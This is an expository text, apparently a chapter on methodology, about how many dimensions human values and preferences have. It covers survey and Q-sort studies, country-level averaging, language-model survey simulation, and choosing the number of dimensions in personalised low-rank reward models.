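Factor analysis assumes that a judgment rises or falls steadily with a person's position on a latent dimension. This is wrong when people prefer a certain amount of something. For example, a parent who wants a moderately strict school may rate a very lax school and a very strict one equally low. Ideal-point models, also called unfolding models, allow for this. Borg and colleagues describe value judgments this way, where each person has a position relative to the circle of values and prefers the values closest to that position.

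Suppose parents differ only in how strict they want a school to be, x, and they rate a school of strictness p at

rating = constant − (x − p)² = constant − p² + 2px − x².

The constant and p² are the same for all parents, so subtracting each school's average removes them and leaves 2px and −x². Because x and x² are not proportional, the table has two between-person dimensions, although parents differ in only one way.

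Parents with moderate preferences give higher ratings because they are never very far from any of the schools. This produces the extra dimension, −x², which has the same loading on every school and so looks just like a tendency to give high ratings. Subtracting each parent's average rating removes this dimension only because ratings fall with the square of the distance from the parent's ideal. If they fall in some other way, such as levelling off far from the ideal, extra dimensions can remain even after the subtraction.

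A general dimension in ratings can come from how people use the scale, how much they care about values overall, or a preference for the middle. An analyst who subtracts it as a bias assumes the first explanation.

### Sorting statements and counting viewpoints

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a Q-sort, in which people sort statements into columns with a fixed number of places. Thirty-five people from 22 countries sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, scored from −4 to +4. The top and bottom columns each had 8 places, and the middle had 28. Everyone's scores therefore had the same average and spread, so nobody could call everything important or show stronger feelings overall than anyone else.

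The researchers then correlated people instead of items. Two people correlate highly if they put the same statements near the top and the same ones near the bottom. A factor in this analysis is a viewpoint, a typical way of sorting the statements that several people share. Zheng and colleagues kept three, which they named after consulting experts:

| Viewpoint | People who define it |
|---|---|
| Empathic Protection | 22 |
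| Civic Decency | 8 |
| Liberty & Accountability | 5 |

They chose three factors using parallel analysis and a scree plot. The analysis reverses the usual roles, treating the 35 people as items and the 140 statements as respondents. If each person contributes a variance of 1, the formula for noise gives eigenvalues of up to about (1 + √(35/140))² = 2.25 for completely unrelated sorts. A viewpoint held by only one or two people would therefore usually go undetected.

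The number of viewpoints found depends on who takes part, just as the number of dimensions found with a questionnaire depends on its items. If Zheng and colleagues had recruited ten more people who shared one of the undetected viewpoints, they would probably have found a fourth. They report that the three viewpoints hardly changed when they left out one person at a time, with average correlations of 0.95 or higher, so no single person determined the result. A different group of 35 might still have produced another number, and they present the three viewpoints as specific to these statements and this sample.

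Three viewpoints can reflect as few as two between-person dimensions, plus the priorities that people share, because the analysis does not subtract each statement's average. If all 35 people had sorted the statements identically, the analysis would have produced one viewpoint but no between-person dimensions.

### Whether the structure is in the wording

All of these formats ask people what they value. If the circle of values came only from what the words mean, it should also appear when people judge those meanings rather than their own priorities. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, tested this in seven studies with 1,086 people in the United Kingdom and Brazil. They mapped most of the answers and measured how closely each result matched Schwartz's theory, where 1 is a perfect match.

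| Task in the first five studies | People | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how similar 16 values are to one another | 109 | 0.86 |
| Rate how similar the ten basic values are | 111 (UK), 69 (Brazil) | 0.89, 0.92 |
| Compare 57 specific values with the ten | 156 | 0.80 |
| Compare the 57 with the four higher-order values | 107 | 0.68 |
| Place the 57 on Schwartz's two axes | 167 (UK), 86 (Brazil) | 0.73, 0.72 |

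In the other two studies, people sorted values into piles or arranged them in space, and the results again broadly matched the theory. The first study and the pile sorting are the most convincing, because participants decided for themselves what belonged together. The third, fourth and fifth studies gave people Schwartz's own categories or axes, and participants in the fifth also read a summary of his theory first.

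People's judgments of meaning don't always match their priorities, though. Coelho and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a correlation of only −0.26 between how similar people thought two values were in meaning and how differently they rated their importance. For example, someone may see wealth and ambition as similar ideas but care about only one of them.

In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) built their map without using any human answers. They gave the 57 items for Schwartz's nineteen values to language models that turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then treated each position in the list as if it were a respondent who had rated all 57 items.

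At first almost all the items looked similar, partly because they are worded alike. The researchers therefore subtracted the average embedding of the 57 items from each one. This is the same operation as subtracting a person's average rating from each of their ratings. It likewise guarantees some negative correlations, but it doesn't determine which items will be opposed.

For the best of the five models, the similarities between the 171 pairs of values correlated at 0.74 with those in human answers from 49 countries, explaining 55 percent of the variance. The map was also roughly circular. The model may have seen the questionnaire and Schwartz's theory during training, because both are online. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this affected the results much, since they never told the model what structure they were looking for, but their test can't rule it out.

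The pattern may come from the meaning of the items. Anyone who answers consistently must give similar ratings to "having a good time" and "enjoying life's pleasures", so these items will correlate whatever people's deeper motives are. Alternatively, language may reflect which motives tend to occur together in people. If people who want power also tend to want wealth, they will often mention the two together, and a language model will learn the connection.

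The match does not settle the matter, because the correlations between items depend on people's weights as well as on the loadings. If the weights are unrelated and vary equally, items with more similar loadings correlate more strongly, and items with similar loadings have roughly similar meanings. But if each person gave honesty and kindness the same weight, the answers would not reflect the difference in meaning between the two. So answers that follow meaning also show that people's concern for different values varies at least partly independently.

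Forty-five percent of the human pattern also remains unexplained. Sampling error can account for almost none of this, because the human correlations come from more than 53,000 people. Possible causes include response habits, unreliable measures of some values, flaws in the embeddings, and connections between motives that the wording doesn't reveal.

A better test would keep the meaning of the items fixed and change the people. Comparing Turkey with most other European countries comes close to such a test, because support for equality relates differently to support for gender equality in Turkey. Meaning alone can't explain that difference unless Turkish respondents understood the words very differently.

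## Choosing respondents: individuals, countries and language models

Two populations can answer the same items in the same format and still show different numbers of dimensions, because the number also depends on how weights vary among the people in each population. Researchers have compared the number of dimensions across countries, between better and less informed citizens, and in simulated respondents.

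### The same 21 portraits in 33 countries

Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, analysed answers to the European Social Survey's 21 portraits from 98 national samples in 33 countries, collected between 2002 and 2008. They measured only the two axes of Schwartz's circle, so the dispute over whether these items can separate ten values matters less here. They drew the axes diagonally, so that one contrasts a focus on the person (openness to change and self-enhancement) with a focus on society (self-transcendence and conservation). The other contrasts "growth" values (self-transcendence and openness to change) with "protection" values (conservation and self-enhancement).

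Their model splits each rating into four parts:

rating = overall tendency + position on the person–social axis × loading + position on the growth–protection axis × loading + remainder.

The overall tendency to give high or low ratings, labeled acquiescence in the model, has the same loading on all 21 items. The other loadings come from each item's place on the circle in the combined European data. With all the loadings fixed, the model estimated only how much the people in each sample varied on each factor.

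| Source of variance | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Overall tendency | 12% (Belgium, 2006) | 32% (Turkey, 2008) |
| Person–social axis | 10% (Turkey, 2008) | 29% (Slovakia, 2008) |
| Growth–protection axis | 2% (Turkey, 2008) | 22% (Austria, 2002) |

The growth–protection axis was stronger in more developed countries. Its variance correlated at 0.76 with a development index based on income, insecure employment, women in parliament, broadband and research jobs. The person–social axis showed no such pattern.

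A weak second axis changes which values go together. Self-transcendence and conservation share a focus on society but lie on opposite sides of the growth–protection axis. If the axis for social focus has variance p and the growth–protection axis has variance g, the two groups of values correlate at (p − g)/(p + g), leaving aside noise and the overall tendency. The correlation is zero when the variances are equal, but 0.67 with the Turkish figures of 10 and 2. People who care more about understanding others would then also tend to care more about safety and obeying rules.

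Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz had already found a weaker contrast in less developed countries, but concluded only that the circle fits "somewhat less well" there. Strack and Dobewall go further and argue that the structure can become one-dimensional. In nine samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine, the growth–protection axis accounted for less than 5 percent of the variance. A single item contributes about that much, so researchers following the common rule of thumb would discard the axis. But the rule is a poor guide with samples this large. With 21 items and 2,000 respondents, a dimension is detectable if its eigenvalue is only about 10 percent above the noise, and even the Turkish axis would probably meet that threshold. The axis is much weaker in these samples, but whether the count falls from two to one depends on the cut-off.

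The reason for the shrinkage is also uncertain. Samples with a stronger overall tendency had less variance on the growth–protection axis (r = −0.71). If people rate all the portraits alike, perhaps because they have little experience with questionnaires, their answers cannot show a contrast between the portraits. Part of the difference between countries may therefore come from how people answer. Because the loadings came from the combined data, the model would miss a second dimension that ran in a different direction in Turkey than in Europe as a whole.

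### People who know more about politics

Populations within one country can differ too. Since the 1960s, political scientists have debated Philip Converse's claim that most citizens' opinions are only loosely organised. In *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018) measured how organised opinions are by surveying 1,137 Americans on 13 policies, including taxes, abortion and gun control. Of these respondents, 513 answered again several weeks later.

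They divided the variation in answers into three parts. Ideology is the part explained by a single dimension shared by all the issues. Idiosyncrasy is the part due to stable opinions on individual issues that the shared dimension does not predict. Instability is the variation between the two occasions. They then split the respondents at the median score on a test of political knowledge and estimated a separate ideological dimension for each half.

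| | Low knowledge | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 12% | 23% |
| Idiosyncrasy (the remainder) | 37% | 39% |
| Instability | 51% | 38% |

The better-informed half gave steadier answers, but that only partly explains why ideology accounts for more of the variation in them. Ideology still accounts for 37 percent of the stable variation in that half, compared with 24 percent in the less informed half. The dimensions also differed in content. Opinions on guns and unions were the best predictors of other opinions for less informed people, but some of the worst for better-informed people.

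The contrast with professional politicians is larger still. On the issues put to both groups, one dimension accounted for 55 percent of the variation among state legislators and 15 percent among citizens. An analyst who surveyed only legislators could reasonably describe American politics with a single left-right dimension. Among citizens, adding a second dimension raised the share due to ideology from 14 to 24 percent, which still left most stable opinion unexplained. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, a study of British panel data, likewise finds that idiosyncratic opinions are widespread and affect how people vote.

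### Differences between people and between countries

Many published dimensions describe countries instead of people. The researcher averages the answers within each country and then looks for dimensions in the table of averages. This can remove a dimension completely. Suppose two people in each of three countries rate the importance of religion and of helping strangers, in that order:

| | First person | Second person | Country average |
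|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2, 3 | 2, 7 | 2, 5 |
| Country B | 5, 3 | 5, 7 | 5, 5 |
| Country C | 8, 3 | 8, 7 | 8, 5 |

The six people differ on two independent dimensions, religion and helping strangers. The country averages differ only on religion, because every country has the same average for helping strangers. A map of these countries based on religion would explain all the variance between them, but it could not distinguish people from the same country, who differ only on helping strangers.

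Averaging also makes weak patterns look strong. Suppose country differences account for 10 percent of the variance in answers to each of two questions and are identical for both, while the rest of the variance is unrelated. Individuals' answers to the two questions then correlate at 0.1. Averaging 1,000 people per country almost cancels out the personal differences and raises the correlation to 0.99.

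The Inglehart–Welzel map places countries on two axes, traditional versus secular-rational values and survival versus self-expression values. These axes explain more than 70 percent of the variance between countries in ten indicators, such as the importance of God, national pride, trust in others and acceptance of homosexuality. That is a strong result about countries, but the number of dimensions is open to debate. Li and Bond re-analysed the data in 2010 and found one factor more appropriate, and Inglehart later made a similar observation.

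The 70 percent leaves out variation within countries, which can be much larger. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) examined 15 attitude questions in 28 European countries. They divided the explained variance among country, personal circumstances and values, and attributed about 6 percent of the variance between individuals to country. If the same figure held for the ten indicators, 70 percent of the variance between countries would be about 4 percent of the variance between individuals. Country probably accounts for more of the variance worldwide, since European countries are relatively alike. People within a country may also differ along the same two axes, but only an analysis of individual answers can show whether they do.

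The Social Axioms Survey shows how results can differ between individuals and cultures. It measures beliefs about how the world works, such as "powerful people tend to exploit others", so it is only an analogy for values. Among individuals, its 60 items form five factors: social cynicism, social complexity (the belief that problems have many solutions and people behave inconsistently), reward for application (the belief that effort pays), religiosity and fate control. When Michael Bond, Kwok Leung and colleagues analysed averages from 41 cultures, they found two factors. One was social cynicism, almost unchanged, and the other combined items from the remaining four.

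Cultures with stronger average belief in fate also tended to have stronger average belief in religion and in the rewards of effort, even though these beliefs vary separately among individuals. Some of the drop from five dimensions to two may be due to sample size, because a weak dimension is harder to detect in 41 averages than in a survey of thousands of people. A later study of 33 countries again supported the five individual-level factors, but its country-level results were less consistent.

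### Two country axes in a test of reward models

AI researchers have used the Inglehart–Welzel map to decide which values to test. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures whether a reward model, or a language model acting as a judge, can choose the response that suits a particular user. The model receives a description of the user's values and preferred style, followed by two responses. In some pairs the responses take different positions on a value question, and in others they differ only in style.

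They started from the map's ten questions because these "efficiently" capture two "orthogonal" dimensions and explain 70 to 75 percent of the variance between countries. They then sorted about 94,000 survey respondents into four quadrants:

| | Survival | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 41.0% | 12.8% |
| Secular-rational | 17.2% | 29.0% |

These percentages suggest that the two dimensions are related among individuals. Of all respondents, 53.8 percent are traditional and 58.2 percent are on the survival side. If the two were unrelated, about 31 percent would be both, but 41 percent are, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39 between the two classifications. Some of this correlation may come from differences between countries, since the table pools people from all of them.

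Ghate and colleagues chose the benchmark's 18 combinations of values to cover the four quadrants, but the benchmark also draws on other survey topics. They added 14 questions on these topics to the original ten, and each full profile contains about 200 statements based on survey answers. Crossing the 18 value profiles with 16 style profiles, 24 conversations and several versions of each pair gave 165,888 comparisons.

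The best models chose correctly less than 75 percent of the time with the full profile, but more than 99 percent of the time with only the relevant statements. The second figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when given only the relevant information. Still, the gap is good evidence that models have trouble finding and applying the relevant preference in a long profile.

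The quadrants are a reasonable way to include some major cultural contrasts in a test. They do not show that two numbers describe a user's values, or that a model which serves all four quadrants well will serve the people within them. For example, two secular users who favour self-expression may disagree about immigration. The accuracy figures cannot test the two-dimensional account either, because the correct answer to a value comparison depends on the user's position on one statement, not on an axis.

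Ghate and colleagues generated the comparisons artificially because they needed to know the correct answer and vary values separately from style, and existing collections of human choices did not allow this. They acknowledge that the World Values Survey comes from a particular survey tradition and "omits many culturally specific values", such as Indigenous world views.

### Survey answers and language models' estimates

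Some researchers ask language models to estimate human answers, but the estimates may have fewer dimensions than the answers. In an early study, Strimling, Krueger and Karlsson (2024) asked GPT-4 in October 2023 how justifiable people in each of 63 countries consider 18 kinds of behaviour. *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality* compares these estimates with average survey answers.

The survey averages had two components. One covered personal and sexual matters, such as divorce and abortion, and the other mostly covered violence and dishonesty, such as wife-beating and bribery. Together they explained 78 percent of the variance between countries. In GPT-4's estimates, a single component explained 78 percent. Countries' real averages in the two areas were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.14, but GPT-4's estimates correlated at −0.86. GPT-4 had in effect placed countries on a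 line from liberal to conservative and estimated that the more conservative ones were more tolerant of violence and dishonesty.

The two survey components also differ from the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, although both pairs come from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. None of the map's ten indicators covers violence or dishonesty, so the map could not have shown a separate dimension for them.

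GPT-4 is now an old model, and it was estimating country averages. More recent studies simulate individuals. Suchecki and Florès gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini descriptions of 14,000 real participants in the European Social Survey, including their answers to the 21 value portraits, and asked the models to answer 15 attitude questions as those people. They measured the number of dimensions with the participation ratio,

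(sum of eigenvalues)² ÷ sum of squared eigenvalues,

which is 15 if the 15 questions are unrelated and 1 if they all move together. The ratio was 9.67 for the real answers, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini.

The models' answers depended heavily on whichever stated value was closest in meaning to the question. For example, valuing equal treatment accounted for 67 percent of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers about reducing income differences, compared with 14 percent for people. If the same few values were used to answer many questions, the answers would be more correlated and have fewer dimensions.

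But noise probably explains much of the gap. Random error weakens the correlations between questions, which raises the participation ratio. In the American survey of 13 policies, instability made up 45 percent of the variation. If the European answers were equally unstable, removing the noise would lower the human ratio from 9.67 to about 5.3. The same correction would lower GPT-5-mini's ratio only to about 4.2, because its answers vary little when it receives the same description again. The European answers may be more stable than the American ones, so the true gap could be anywhere from modest to large.

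*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) provides evidence that noise isn't the whole explanation. The researchers gave Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and GPT-6.1-Sol short descriptions of American survey respondents, including party and ideology. Across three surveys, the simulated answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's answers. On one survey, the ratio for Qwen was 1.7, and it was still 1.2 after the researchers adjusted the answers to match real averages within each party. The simulated people were then only about half as consistent as real ones when asked twice, and noisier answers should have been less correlated than real people's.

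GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest ratio, but it answered all of a person's questions at once, which may have made its answers more uniform. Bang and colleagues compare the simulated public to a population of ideologues, whose views are much more tightly organised than those of ordinary citizens. When they made each simulated person consistently depart from the party line on particular issues, the ratio for Qwen on the same survey fell to 1.1. All three were American political surveys, so the size of the effect may differ for other values and countries.

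## Choosing the number of dimensions in a reward model

A standard reward model gives a response the same score for every user, so it has no between-person dimensions. Developers who want a model to reflect disagreement must decide how many dimensions to allow. In a low-rank reward model, they set this number, usually called K, before training.

### How a low-rank reward model works

The model starts from e(x,y), the embedding of a prompt x and a response y. All users share K scoring directions, which are lists of numbers as long as the embedding and form the columns of a table V. Multiplying the embedding by a direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives one score. Each user u also has K weights, w_u, and the reward is

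r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)ᵀ V w_u.

This is the factor model again, with a response's K scores as its loadings. But the reward model calculates the loadings from the text, so it can also score responses that nobody has judged.

Suppose someone asks whether to take a job abroad. Response A goes through the consequences in detail, and response B is shorter and more encouraging. Let A's embedding be (2, 2, 0) and B's be (2, 0, 2), though real embeddings often have thousands of entries. One shared direction, (0.5, 1, 0), measures thoroughness, and the other, (0, 0, 1), measures warmth. A's thoroughness is 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 3. Ines weights thoroughness at 1 and warmth at 0.5, and Jonas weights them at 0.5 and 1.5.

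| | Thoroughness | Warmth | Ines's reward | Jonas's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Response B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, Ines therefore has a 73 percent chance of choosing A, and Jonas has an 88 percent chance of choosing B.

Training fits V and the weights together, with the same penalty as in a standard reward model. If Δ is the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the Bradley–Terry probability of user u's choice is σ(Δᵀ V w_u), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). The choices don't determine the individual directions, because replacing thoroughness and warmth with their sum and difference, and adjusting everyone's weights to match, would leave all the predictions unchanged.

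For a new user, V stays fixed and only the K weights are unknown. Suppose Karim chooses A. The responses differ by +2 on thoroughness and −2 on warmth, so his choice depends only on the difference between his two weights and suggests that thoroughness matters more to him. To learn whether he cares about both or neither, the developer needs another pair, such as a thorough and warm response against one that is neither. Estimating K weights takes at least K pairs, each contrasting the responses in a different way, and usually more because choices are noisy. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by always asking about the pair whose outcome is most uncertain given the current estimate of the user's weights. Fifteen choices between pairs selected this way worked as well as more than 40 between randomly selected pairs.

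The meaning of K, the number of dimensions, depends on the model. In LoRe, a method from 2025, each user's weights on the K directions must be at least zero and add up to 1. Such weights can vary in only K − 1 independent ways, so with K = 1 everyone has the same reward. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights, so two people can have opposite preferences even with K = 1. On artificial data full of such disagreements, LoRe with K = 1 predicted 51 percent of choices, about the same as guessing, while the model with negative weights predicted 89 percent. LoRe needed K = 2 to reach 89 percent, because one direction can then be the reverse of the other.

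### What studies found when they varied K

Shenfeld's team tested different numbers of shared scoring functions on PRISM, with 40 choices from each user. Accuracy improved up to six functions and only slightly beyond that. A scree plot of the training choices bent at about the same number.

However, GPT-4o made these choices. Shenfeld and colleagues had it play 1,500 PRISM participants, using their profiles, because the method needs many users to judge the same pairs and the real participants hadn't. They also kept only controversial prompts and had a language model rewrite one response in each pair to suit a randomly selected user. Six may therefore be the number of dimensions in how GPT-4o applies profiles to responses designed to divide opinion. Simulated survey answers tend to have fewer dimensions than real ones, but selecting controversial prompts probably raises the number, so it is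 hard to guess whether six is too low or too high for the real participants.

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the participants' own choices. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, improved slightly with two functions instead of one, and adding more made no noticeable difference. This is only weak evidence that two functions are enough to represent people's preferences, because the method gives every user the same starting weights and adjusts them in a single step. If users' weights stay close together, extra functions have little effect, even when users' preferences differ widely.

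In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) tried using between 4 and 20 scoring functions. Twelve worked best on PRISM, although each user provided only about nine choices for fitting. Nine choices can't determine twelve separate weights, so the model instead uses the choices to place the user in a space shared by all users, and gives more weight to the scoring functions nearby.

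| Study | Who chose | Choices for fitting each user | Best K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | GPT-4o playing PRISM participants | 40 | About 6 |
| Cai and colleagues | PRISM participants | About 3 conversations | Any above 1 |
| Lee and colleagues | PRISM participants | About 9 | 12 |
| Lee and colleagues | People comparing summaries of Reddit posts | 100 or 150 | 8 |
| Lee and colleagues | Artificial users | 45 | 8 |

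The last row is a useful check because the right answer is known. Each artificial user was a random mixture of ten existing reward models, so at most ten functions were needed. The researchers tried 8 and 12 but not 10, and accuracy declined only marginally above 8. Their method therefore came close to the right number in a case with clean data and strong disagreements.

Real choices are much harder to predict. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues' personalised method reached 64.9 percent accuracy using the same embeddings as most of the methods they compared, while a single shared reward model reached 64.4 percent. Most of the other personalised methods did no better than the shared model. Lee and colleagues reported a larger gain, from 60.1 to 61.8 percent. If personalisation adds a percentage point or two in total, the difference between using eight functions and twelve is probably a fraction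 of a point.

### Separating shared preferences from personal ones

Even a gain of a point or two may not come from the personal weights, because a personalised model and a separately trained shared model can differ in other ways. Eldagla and colleagues used two methods to fit a single shared direction, without personalisation, to the same PRISM choices. One method predicted 57.6 percent of held-out choices and the other 63.3 percent.

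Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, allows a cleaner comparison. It splits each user's weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u.

The first part, w̄, is the same for everyone, and the second, δ_u, is how user u differs from it. Separate penalties on the size of the shared reward and of the personal differences help keep the model from fitting noise. After training, the researchers can set every δ_u to zero so that the model uses only the shared reward. The change in accuracy measures how much the personal parts contributed.

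They applied this to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from people in five countries. From Community Alignment they took 200 users who had made English-language choices, with a median of 225 choices each. They tried K = 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20. The pretrained reward model that supplied the embeddings predicted 64 percent of held-out choices, and the new model predicted about 67 percent at every K. Setting the personal parts to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. All of the improvement came from the shared direction, so these data gave no reason to prefer one K over another.

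Nor did the personal parts help when the researchers removed the penalty on them, or when they looked only at the 37 users with at least 250 choices. They also fitted the shared parts on 140 users and adapted the model to the other 60:

| Choices from each new user | Shared weights only | After adapting to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
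| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Adapting to a few choices made predictions slightly worse on average, as one would expect if the model was fitting noise.

On two real datasets, Eldagla and colleagues predicted each user's choices about as accurately with another user's direction as with the user's own. A method that couldn't detect personal preferences would give the same result, so they also tested theirs on artificial data, in which 60 users judged the same responses according to different mixtures of ten concepts. There, predictions were 40 percentage points more accurate with the user's own direction than with another user's.

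They also planted a disagreement in PRISM's real embeddings by dividing users into two camps with opposite preferences along one direction. With 15 choices per user, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. But this was an easy test because the planted signal was half as large as the typical difference between two responses' embeddings. If such a difference were spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, only about 1/64 of its length would lie along any one of them, which is about 32 times smaller than the planted signal. The model can find a big, simple disagreement from 15 choices per user, but it might still miss several subtle ones.

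The artificial data also show that the best K can be smaller than the number of dimensions in people's preferences. One direction predicted 89 percent of choices, and accuracy stopped improving by K = 4, although the users' preferences involved ten concepts. Some of those concepts overlapped, so there were probably fewer than ten independent directions. The model predicted choices well without describing each user accurately, since it matched only about half of them to their own planted direction.

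The best number of dimensions also depends on the fitting method. On Community Alignment, LoRe predicted 99.5 percent of its training choices but only 61 percent of new ones, and it did best with one direction (K = 1). With the other method, any number from 1 to 20 was equally good.

A formatting error had made LoRe look far better than this. In the code released with it, chosen responses appeared as ordinary text, but rejected ones appeared in brackets and quotation marks. The model could identify the chosen response by its punctuation, and its accuracy was about 98 percent. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected the error, accuracy fell to about 59 percent. Before the correction, all the scoring directions had converged on one that detected the formatting, so someone who examined only those directions might have concluded that human preferences are one-dimensional.

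These results don't explain why the personal parts did not help. The users may have agreed about most of these responses, apart from noise. Alternatively, the embeddings may not capture what the users disagreed about, because they come from a reward model trained to predict preferences in general. Eldagla and colleagues conclude only that their method found no useful personal differences in these data.

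### Groups of raters instead of weights

Another way to represent disagreement is to sort people into groups. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a "value profile", a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model used the profile to predict the person's other ratings. To form groups, the researchers searched 100 candidate profiles for the two, four or eight that best predicted ratings when each rater was assigned one profile from the set.

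Supplying a rater's example ratings directly improved predictions. Sorting raters into two groups, each with a shared profile, kept 60 percent of that improvement for DICES, where people rate the toxicity of chatbot conversations, and 51 percent for OpinionQA, a set of American opinion surveys. Eight profiles worked about as well as giving each rater their own. Grouping was less effective for a hate speech dataset and for ValuePrism, a collection of moral judgments, though more groups still helped.

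Eight groups of raters may differ along only one dimension. If raters varied along one continuous, bell-shaped dimension, the best division into two groups would capture 64 percent of the variance, and eight groups would capture 97 percent. The DICES results look much like this, although the study measured prediction error rather than variance. With two groups, the DICES profiles describe people with a high tolerance for offensive language and people who are sensitive to potential harm, which could easily be two halves of one scale. With four groups, some profiles also mention context and intent, which may be a second dimension.

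For the datasets where grouping worked less well, Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily tell whether disagreement has more dimensions or their method failed to find the right groups. For ValuePrism, they treated each value, right or duty as a separate rater, so the many groups the dataset seems to need aren't evidence of how people differ.

### Finding directions without knowing who chose

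Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for scoring directions without fitting any users. They took 550,000 pairs of responses in which a person or a language model had chosen one. For each pair they calculated

z = embedding of the chosen response − embedding of the rejected response,

and applied PCA to these differences. Each principal component then serves as a scoring function. They call the result Decomposed Reward Models. The smaller of their two main models has embeddings with 2,048 entries and therefore 2,048 components.

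The researchers tested the first 100 components on benchmarks for qualities such as safety, reasoning and humour. In the smaller model, component 9 picked the right response in 96 percent of the humour examples, compared with 69 percent for a single reward function trained on the same data. Most of the components that did well came before component 40. Later components may also contain useful information, but the researchers did not test them individually.

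It would be easy to read this as evidence that people's preferences vary along about 40 dimensions. But PCA obtains the components from the covariance table of the differences,

Σ = average of zzᵀ,

after subtracting the average difference from every z. The average runs over response pairs, and nothing in the table records who made each choice. One person making all 550,000 choices would produce the same table as 550,000 people making the same choices once each.

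Which response people choose also hardly affects the covariance table. In the earlier example, z is (0, 2, −2) when Ines chooses A and (0, −2, 2) when Jonas chooses B. These vectors differ only in sign, so both choices contribute the same zzᵀ. The table would be the same if everybody in the dataset had preferred the other response, and if they had all chosen by coin toss, it would differ only because of the average that PCA subtracts.

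The eigenvalues therefore describe item dimensions, meaning how the responses in the dataset differ and how strongly the embedding represents those differences. If many pairs contrast a long response with a short one, length may produce a large eigenvalue even if nobody cares about it. The strong performance of early components shows where this embedding stores useful information, but it is weak evidence that human values are simple.

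Luo and colleagues justify PCA with an approximation that links it to preference learning. They look for the direction w that maximises

average of log σ(wᵀz) − λ‖w‖²,

where λ is a positive number that penalises long directions. They assume that the differences z have an average of zero. At the maximum,

average of (1 − σ(wᵀz))z = 2λw.

When wᵀz is small, 1 − σ(s) is approximately 1/2 + cs, where c is a constant. The 1/2 drops out because z has mean zero, which leaves cΣw = 2λw. This looks like the equation for a principal component.

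But c is negative. The slope of σ at zero is 1/4, so c = −1/4 and the equation becomes

Σw = −8λw.

The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are variances and can't be negative, so the only solution is w = 0. This makes sense because subtracting the average difference between chosen and rejected responses removes the main evidence of what people prefer. If w must have length 1, as in another version of the problem in the paper, the approximation selects the direction with the least variance, whereas PCA ranks the direction with the most variance first.

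Suppose the average difference, m, is kept, and Σ is the average of zzᵀ without any subtraction. The same approximation then gives

w = 2(Σ + 8λI)⁻¹m,

where I is the identity matrix. The preference now comes from m, and a large variance along a component reduces that component's influence. Luo and colleagues do say that the link is approximate and that the two methods are not equivalent, but the algebra doesn't support even an approximate link.

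The components can still be useful scoring functions. Weighting 100 of them using five examples of each quality raised accuracy on one benchmark to 90 percent, from 71 percent for the single trained function. With the same procedure, 100 random directions reached 85 percent, so most of the gain came from having many different scores to reweight, and PCA added about five points. With only three examples, fewer components sometimes worked better, probably because three examples gave too little information to weight 100 components.

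### A procedure for choosing K

Parallel analysis is hard to apply to reward models because most users judge different pairs, which leaves the table of choices nearly empty. Held-out prediction is more practical, but the result depends on what the developer holds out, so it makes sense to run the test in three stages.

The developer first holds out some users and learns the shared directions, V, from the other users' choices. The developer then fits each held-out user's weights to some of that user's choices and predicts the rest. This tests whether the shared directions also describe people who were not used to learn them.

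The second stage is to hold out items as well. Shenfeld and colleagues did this by testing on new users and new prompts together. All of a prompt's responses should be held out with it. Otherwise, a test response may also appear in the training data, where the model can learn that it usually wins. This improves accuracy without showing that the model captures anyone's preferences.

The third stage is to hold out whole topics, such as religion or family life. The personalisation studies above split their data by user, prompt or conversation, so a test question could closely resemble one from training. Priorities shifted between topics in the Re3Culture dataset, so directions that predict judgments about work might fail for questions about religion. Some evidence suggests that even shared preferences transfer poorly. Eldagla and colleagues found that the shared direction from PRISM predicted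 60 percent of choices in Community Alignment, compared with 64 percent for the pretrained reward model and 71 percent for a direction fitted to Community Alignment itself.

At every stage, the developer should also test the same model with every user's personal weights set to the average, and again with each user's weights swapped for someone else's. If accuracy stays the same, the extra dimensions aren't capturing personal preferences. Adding artificial disagreements of different strengths to the data shows how large a real one must be for the model to detect it.

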